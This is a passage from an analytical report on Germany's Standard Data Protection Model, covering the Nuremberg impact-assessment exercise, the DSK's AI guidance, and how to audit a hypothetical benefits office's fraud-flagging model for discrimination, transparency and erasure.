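The office might object that the 13 employees stand in for sick colleagues, and that a manager reviews the access log each month. The reference measure is role-based access. With a monthly review, the manager can find misuse only after it has happened, so the review would hardly count as equivalent when the protection need is high. Temporary access that a manager grants for each absence and that ends automatically could have much the same effect as the reference measure.

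At the next audit, the auditor would count the overdue files again. If the office had deleted all 1,800 by hand without changing the software, a new backlog would probably be forming already.

### The pay-as-you-drive exercise

Authority staff have published a full worked case of their own. Several German authorities met in Nuremberg on 19 July 2017 to test two methods of impact assessment on a fictional car insurer. One team used version 1.0 of the SDM, and the other used ISO/IEC 29134, an international standard for privacy impact assessments. *Erläuterungen zum Planspiel Datenschutzfolgenabschätzung*, an introduction by BayLDA, the Bavarian authority that hosted the workshop, explains that the authorities had no real cases yet.

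The organisers deliberately filled the case with problems. The insurer, "Insight AG", offers a discount for safe driving. A box in the car records its position to within one to three metres every second, along with engine data and the seat position. The box sends this data to a cloud provider in Bangladesh, protected only by a home-made encryption method. The insurer also uses the driver's number of pub visits and presumed ethnic origin to calculate the score.

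*Durchführung einer Datenschutz-Folgenabschätzung gem. Art. 35 DSGVO* (Gonscherowski, Herber and colleagues, 2017) contains the SDM team's assessment. It combines the SDM with a four-phase framework (preparation, assessment, measures and report) that Hansen, Felix Bieker and Michael Friedewald set out in a 2016 article. The framework also came from a white paper, whose third edition, Friedewald and Bieker's *Datenschutz-Folgenabschätzung* (2017), lists Hansen among its editors. Hansen helped to shape the procedure around the SDM, but Rost and four others wrote the assessment.

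Gonscherowski and colleagues mainly recommended calculating the score inside the box and sending the insurer only the result, perhaps once a week and with the driver's consent. This would remove the risks of the cloud services, which better encryption would only reduce. The insurer would have to accept a less precise score and more business risk. Their assessment began at the socket where the box is plugged in and left aside the legal basis for collecting the data in the car, which they called the main problem.

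Participants at the workshop objected that the team had neglected the GDPR's risk formula, which combines likelihood and severity. The ISO-based assessment, BayLDA's *Musterbeispiel „Insight AG“*, applied this formula to each event separately. In one entry of its risk table, an outside worker in the United States deletes backup data. The entry lists a likelihood of 2, a severity of 2 and an overall result of 4.

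The SDM team replied that the main risk to people's rights comes from how the organisation itself behaves, and that single damaging events matter much less. An auditor can check fairly precisely whether an insurer has implemented a requirement, but can only guess at the probability that someone will delete a backup. This is a good argument against relying on the formula alone, but it doesn't justify leaving likelihood out, because a controller still has to decide which problems to tackle first. The team conceded that it could have used the formula more often and had named some risks without properly assessing them. Version 3.1 of the SDM accommodates both sides by defining risk in terms of severity and likelihood while also treating the organisation's own unlawful processing as harm.

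The planned comparison of the two methods never took place. Each team gave a 45-minute talk, but nobody had agreed on criteria for comparing them. Gonscherowski and colleagues regretted this, and concluded that the seven goals allow a complete assessment of the risks to data subjects. This conclusion calls for some caution because they also wrote that demonstrating the SDM's suitability was a central motive for their work, and Rost was one of the model's developers. The exercise shows that trained staff can carry out an impact assessment with the SDM and find a useful design change, but not that they did better than they would have with the ISO standard.

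### Data protection and IT security

In the exercise, Gonscherowski and colleagues also found that technicians often misunderstood "protective measures" to mean only defending confidentiality and integrity. They proposed separating measures into design (calculating the score in the box), empowerment (giving drivers tools to protect themselves), restriction (encryption and access rights) and control (logs and checks). A technician who hears only "protection" may think of encryption and not ask whether the data need to leave the car.

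The SDM's close relationship with IT-Grundschutz, the BSI's security method, saves work but makes this confusion more likely. Both methods describe a processing activity in the same way and grade protection needs in three levels, so an organisation can reuse much of its documentation. But IT-Grundschutz covers harm to the organisation, whereas the SDM covers harm to the people whose data it processes. For example, a counselling centre might lose little if it mislaid a short list of clients with addictions, but the clients could lose their jobs.

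The same activity can have a normal protection need under IT-Grundschutz and a high one under the SDM. In that case, the Datenschutzkonferenz tells the organisation either to apply the measures for the higher level or to find out why the results differ. Data protection requirements take precedence, and the organisation must document its decision.

The BSI's Standard 200-2 refers users to the SDM for determining the risk to people's basic rights. Under the BSI's data protection module, CON.2, organisations should check whether they apply the SDM. They can leave out any of its goals, the method or the reference measures without violating the module, as long as they give reasons.

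### How well the model works in practice

According to ULD's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2026*, the working group that maintains the SDM spent part of 2025 investigating why people still use it too little. The group concluded that the SDM translates very well between legal and operational requirements but offers no step-by-step method for a typical audit. Experienced data protection officers can build their own procedure from the model, especially with the SDM cube, but less experienced officers, who can often spend only a small part of their working time on the task, want much more guidance. The group is therefore planning a special edition under the motto "from model to method".

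This admission is notable because the SDM's subtitle already calls it a method for advising and auditing. It is also more credible coming from the people who maintain the model, since they would have good reason to report success. ULD gives no figures for how many audits have used the SDM.

There is little evidence that the SDM makes audits more consistent. A proper test would have several authorities separately audit the same case with the SDM and then compare their findings. The Nuremberg exercise could not have been such a test even if the comparison had gone ahead, because only one team used the SDM. At the end of 2024 the DSK asked the working group for a checklist comparing the SDM with other methods, but the group has postponed it until the other work is finished.

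The authorities are also pursuing uniform audits in other ways. In December 2025 the Datenschutzkonferenz (2025) adopted a standardised audit process for digital public services. Many of these services are developed once and used by several states, so they would be a good test of whether different authorities reach the same result.

The amount of work is a serious obstacle for small organisations. The pay-as-you-drive assessment takes up 63 pages, including its appendices, for a case described in less than two. BayLDA adds that a real assessment would need a much longer description of the system. The DSK allows a simpler analysis when the risk is lower, but a part-time officer still has to know the model well enough to simplify it safely.

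Pohle, Bergemann and Schallaböck argue in *Für eine Digitalisierung des Datenschutzes* that practical data protection still relies largely on manual work, with many incompatible formats and no established standards for impact assessments. The SDM's working group has begun to address the need for automation. ULD reports that the group will write future measures as sentences with a fixed structure, an idea it took from the latest version of IT-Grundschutz. In the long run, this should allow auditors to automate more of their checks and make them more complete.

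Fixed wording could also encourage box-ticking. An organisation can already mark a measure as "fully implemented" in the Excel tool from Stiftung Datenschutz without testing it. The target-actual comparison is the SDM's main safeguard against this, because it requires evidence from actual operation. Software could compare the 38 people with access in the benefits office with an approved list of 25, but someone would still have to check that the 25 people on the list need the files.

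## Applying the model to algorithmic and AI systems

### Who has to design the system properly

In the foreword to ULD's 2026 annual report, Hansen uses two American cases to show that data are a form of power. The immigration authority ICE scans faces with smart glasses and body cameras and compares them with databases. The Department of Government Efficiency, whose task was to review efficiency, accessed and copied sensitive data on millions of people. Hansen sees no trace of purpose limitation there. She wants European administrations to depend less on suppliers that do not reliably uphold European values, and expects this to bring more transparency. She argues from purpose limitation and transparency without naming the SDM or its protection goals.

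Hansen wrote the foreword herself, and the chapters give the position of ULD, the office she headed (her term was due to end in September 2026). In one chapter, ULD argues for data protection by design. Article 25 of the GDPR obliges the controller to build data protection into the processing from the start. But controllers mostly buy their software, so the manufacturer has already made many of the important decisions. The GDPR puts no duty on manufacturers as such, and one of its recitals merely suggests encouraging them. ULD calls this a flaw in the regulation and reports that even controllers who ask suppliers precise questions struggle to get the information they need to prove compliance.

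The problem is worse with AI because a model's behaviour depends largely on its training data, which the buyer may never see, whereas a programmer writes the rules of ordinary software. ULD points to the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, as a better example because it gives providers design duties and requires technical documentation. If the GDPR did the same, controllers could receive much of the information for their threshold analysis and impact assessment in a standard form.

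Better design would not be enough to make a system controllable. As Hansen said in 2015, an IT system alone often cannot provide intervenability. For example, a button for overruling an AI system is of little use if no staff member has the time or authority to press it.

### Automated decisions in the SDM

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The SDM handbook divides the requirements for such decisions, and for the profiling behind them, among three goals:

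- Under integrity, profiling must be free of errors and discrimination. The measures include cleaning the training data and validating the results.
- Under transparency, the controller documents the factors it uses for profiling and scoring.
- Under intervenability, a person must be able to step in and change the decision.

If a bank's scoring model wrongly rejects a loan application, a clerk can overrule the decision for that applicant, but the faulty model stays in use. Correcting the model helps future applicants, but someone still has to reopen the rejected application. An auditor therefore has to check both how the bank reviews individual decisions and how it corrects the model.

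### The 2025 guidance

In a press release of 17 June, the DSK (2025) announced guidance on developing and operating AI systems. The DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu empfohlenen technischen und organisatorischen Maßnahmen bei der Entwicklung* (2025) is mainly for manufacturers and developers. The DSK had already published guidance in May 2024 for organisations that only want to use AI. In October 2025 it added a third text on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model draws on an organisation's documents to answer questions.

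The June guidance divides the life of an AI system into four phases. In the design phase, the developer sets the requirements and obtains raw data. The development phase covers preparing the data, training the model and validating it. In the introduction phase, the system is installed and configured. The operation and monitoring phase covers its use, regular checks and any further training. The developer is usually the controller in the first two phases, and the organisation using the system in the last two.

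The DSK then goes through the seven goals in each phase. A dash means that it sees no requirements beyond those for any other IT system:

| Goal | Design | Development | Introduction | Operation and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Try synthetic or anonymised data; use the year of birth instead of the full date | Give each component only the data it needs | Leave out training data if the model runs without them | Retrain the model if some of the data prove unnecessary |
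| Availability | Set up data management systems for prompt access | Plan backups and spare parts for training runs that last months | – | – |
| Integrity | Check sources, labels and bias | Keep training and test data apart; test with noisy data | – | Watch for changes in behaviour; filter out invalid inputs |
| Confidentiality | Plan techniques that stop the model from memorising people | Test whether the model repeats its training data | Encrypt models that contain personal data | Prevent users from extracting training data |
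| Unlinkability | Do not use substitutes for data that the law forbids | Train only for the stated purpose | – | – |
| Transparency | Record the purpose, legal basis, data sources and candidate algorithms | Record how and where the data were prepared | Explain in plain language how the system works and how people can intervene | Make outputs that matter for a decision reproducible |
| Intervenability | Leave people time to exercise their rights before training starts | Let users question the outputs | – | Hold an output until a person approves it; correct and erase data |

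The DSK defines unlinkability here as using data only for the specified purpose, which fits purpose limitation better than the handbook's definition.

Data minimisation and integrity conflict more sharply in AI than in most other systems. A developer who removes too much data may leave some groups poorly represented, and the model will make more mistakes about them. The DSK recommends starting with a small pilot dataset, enlarging it step by step only if necessary, and deleting any data that proves unnecessary. The developer should also write down in advance how it expects each category of data to influence the model, and test those expectations during training and use.

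Where an AI system supports human decisions, the DSK suggests ways to stop staff from just clicking "approve". The system can wait until somebody has reviewed the output, enforce a minimum review time or show how uncertain the result is. These measures give staff a chance to think, but an auditor would still need to check whether they use it, for example by counting how often staff reject the system's suggestions.

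### What changed from 2019

The DSK (2019) had published a position paper on the same subject on 6 November 2019. In the accompanying resolution, the DSK said it had examined the phases of an AI system's life against the seven goals, so it used the same method. The earlier paper divided the system's life into six phases, including separate ones for preparing data, training, validation and feedback.

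The scope of the DSK's AI guidance has grown. In 2019 the DSK equated AI with machine learning and listed methods ranging from linear regression to neural networks. The 2025 guidance uses the AI Act's definition and covers large language models, image generators and RAG. The DSK has also softened its view of the risk. In 2019 it wrote that AI systems usually create high risks to people's rights, and in 2025 it wrote that they can create such risks.

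The 2019 paper was stricter than the 2025 guidance about the choice of model. If a fully predictable system and a less predictable one performed about equally well, the controller had to use the predictable one. To use the less predictable system, the controller had to show in figures how much better that system performed, and state the risks and their likelihood. The controller also had to justify choosing a neural network over a simpler model such as a decision tree. The 2025 guidance contains no such general duty, although it recommends explainable methods and requires reproducible outputs where a system supports decisions.

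The change is understandable because a decision tree cannot replace a language model. But many public bodies use AI for narrower tasks such as sorting applications, where a simple model may work just as well. An auditor should still ask why the controller did not use one.

### The invented benefits office introduces a fraud model

Suppose the benefits office now uses a model to flag applications for a fraud check. The model wrongly flags 2% of honest applicants in group A and 6% in group B.

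The main defect falls under integrity, because profiling must be free of errors and discrimination. If the office had set a limit of 3% for every group, group B would clearly exceed it. An overall figure could hide this. If only one in ten honest applicants belonged to group B, the combined rate would be 2.4%, and the model would seem to pass.

Auditors assess at the legal stage whether the difference is also unlawful discrimination, which depends partly on who is in group B. The case is far more serious if its members share an ethnic origin than if they are self-employed people whose income is harder to verify. In 2019, the DSK asked controllers to determine in advance which distinctions the law forbids, so that they can test for them.

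The auditor also has to check how the office arrived at the figures. The office finds out whether a flagged applicant is honest only by investigating, and it normally doesn't investigate the others. It therefore needs to check a random sample of unflagged applications too. The number of cases also matters, because with 50 honest applicants in each group, the same percentages would mean one wrong flag in one group and three in the other, a difference that could easily be chance.

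Finding out who belongs to which group can be difficult. Ethnic origin is specially protected under Article 9 of the GDPR, and the office cannot simply guess it from postcodes. According to the DSK, if the law forbids processing certain information, a controller may not infer it from harmless-looking data either, even as an intermediate step. The office would need a legal basis for collecting the information and strict limits on who can access it.

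The auditor could also use the "black-box test" from the 2019 paper, feeding invented applications into the model to see how each detail affects the result. For example, the auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. This would show whether the postcode affects the result, but not how many real people in each group the model wrongly flags.

Under the other six goals, the auditor might ask the following:

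| Goal | Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Does the model need every detail it uses? | Tests with individual details removed |
| Availability | Can staff process applications on time if the model fails? | A trial run without it |
| Confidentiality | Who can see that an applicant was flagged? | Access rights and logs |
| Unlinkability | Did the office collect the training data for this purpose? | The legal review of any change of purpose |
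| Transparency | Can staff reconstruct why the model flagged a particular file? | The factors, the model version and a repeat run |
| Intervenability | Can a caseworker dismiss a flag, and can the applicant object? | The number of dismissed flags and the time taken |

Even when a caseworker makes the final decision, a flag can harm an honest applicant if the office withholds payment during the investigation, because the applicant could then be unable to pay the rent. The auditor should compare waiting times for flagged and unflagged applicants as well as the final decisions.

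The remedy also needs testing. If the office raised the score at which the model flags an application, it would wrongly flag fewer people in both groups but probably miss more fraud, and group B could still fare worse. If a particular detail causes the discrimination, the DSK expects the controller to consider retraining the model without it. The controller must then delete the old model unless logging or transparency duties require it to keep a copy.

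### Erasing data from a trained model

Deleting a file from a database is much simpler than removing its influence from a model. Some models, such as nearest neighbour models, store their training data and cannot run without it, because they compare each new case with the stored examples. A neural network instead stores millions or billions of numbers, and usually nobody can identify which ones represent a particular person.

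The DSK nevertheless requires full erasure where a person has a right to it, including from the model if the model "contains" the information. It generally assumes the model does if the information was in the training data and has appeared in an output. The controller then has to train a new model without the data or use machine unlearning, which means techniques for removing the effect of particular data from an existing model. The controller must also prove that nobody can use the model to identify the data as part of its training set. In the meantime, the controller should filter inputs and outputs, but the DSK does not count filtering as erasure.

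This is consistent with the SDM's rule that hiding data is not deleting them. It is also very demanding, because a training run can take months and a developer that receives new requests every week cannot start again each time. The DSK sets no time limit for using filters "in the meantime", and its test can miss data that a model has memorised but not yet revealed. For these reasons, it is easiest to protect people before training, when a developer can leave their data out or choose a model that is quick to retrain.

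If the benefits office had bought its model, it might also be unable to retrain it without the supplier. The DSK correctly states that organisations can only use systems that developers have designed for lawful use, but this does not help an office that discovers the problem after signing the contract.

### General-purpose models and opaque outputs

The SDM begins with a defined purpose, which the fraud model has. A general-purpose language model can write letters, translate, answer medical questions and do much else. The DSK tells developers to train only for the purposes they set in the design phase and to check for unwanted answers outside those purposes. If the purpose is as broad as "answering questions", hardly any answer would fall outside it, so the check would reveal little.

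The Standard Data Protection Model works better when the controller looks at one particular use. An authority that uses a language model only to summarise letters can decide which letters staff may enter, who sees the summaries and when to delete them. It also has to decide whether to allow further training with these data, which the DSK regards as a change of purpose. But the June guidance does not cover the legal questions raised by collecting training data from the web or the use of another company's model in a new system, both of which are especially relevant to large language models.

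Training or analysis can be unlawful even if nobody uses the results. ULD reports that three credit institutions in Schleswig-Holstein received fines totalling more than €250,000 in 2025. They had given a service provider several thousand customer records so that it could develop models to predict who might want which product. The provider analysed payments and information about customers' neighbourhoods, among other things. The institutions stopped before sending any advertising, but they had no legal basis for the analysis.

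Reproducible outputs only partly solve the problem of opacity. The DSK accepts decisions based on probabilities but not on chance, so the fraud model should give the same application the same score each time. An auditor can then repeat a disputed result, but a neural network can give consistent scores that no one can explain. Black-box tests and error rates show how the model behaves across many cases, but an applicant wants to know why it flagged their application. If the office cannot explain that, it has a good reason to choose a simpler model.

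### Harms beyond personal data

The DSK excludes AI systems that certainly involve no personal data, such as those that predict natural events. This exclusion follows from the SDM's legal basis, but such a system can still hurt people, for example by failing to warn of a flood. The SDM is also poorly suited to assessing harms such as wasted public money.

ULD is helping the state's court of audit write a broader audit guide for AI that combines the GDPR, the AI Act and criteria for trustworthy AI. According to ULD, the guide uses familiar goals such as integrity and intervenability, but adds effectiveness and economy. With these additions, an auditor could ask whether the fraud model finds more fraud than a random check of the same number of files. If it does not, the office is exposing applicants to wrong flags without detecting any more fraud.

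### The EU supervisor's approach

In November 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published guidance on managing the risks of AI. The guidance follows ISO 31000, an international standard under which an organisation identifies, analyses and evaluates risks, then decides how to treat them. The supervisor concentrates on fairness, accuracy, data minimisation, security and the rights of data subjects.

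The supervisor's risk-based procedure would give fairness its own heading in a review of the fraud model, whereas the SDM places discrimination under integrity, where a security specialist might not look for it. The procedure also helps the office decide what to fix first, while the DSK's lists of measures do not rank the problems. However, the DSK's guidance goes through all seven goals, so availability and unlinkability each get a separate check. The office could use the supervisor's procedure to find and rank its risks, and the DSK's guidance to choose measures.

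### Changes to the law

The AI Act applies alongside the GDPR. When ULD completed its 2026 report, Germany had not decided which authorities would supervise AI systems in the states under the Act, but expected to do so during the year. The state data protection authorities remain responsible for personal data in AI systems whatever Germany decides.

In 2025 the European Commission proposed changing both laws in its "Digital Omnibus" package. ULD and the other European authorities objected above all to a new definition of personal data. The change concerns pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names but somebody may still hold the key. ULD argues that the proposed wording does not match the rulings of the EU's Court of Justice and could make some of them irrelevant. A narrower definition would affect the SDM, which covers only personal data. If a developer without the key could treat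 coded benefits files as anonymous, it could train a model on them without applying any of the SDM's seven goals.

ULD wants to use the Commission's next review of digital law, the "digital fitness check", to argue for duties on manufacturers. Germany's federal and state governments have also agreed to press for such duties at EU level. Such a duty could require the supplier of the fraud model to hand over the model's error rates for each group. The GDPR alone does not give the benefits office a right to demand them from a manufacturer that processes no data on its behalf.
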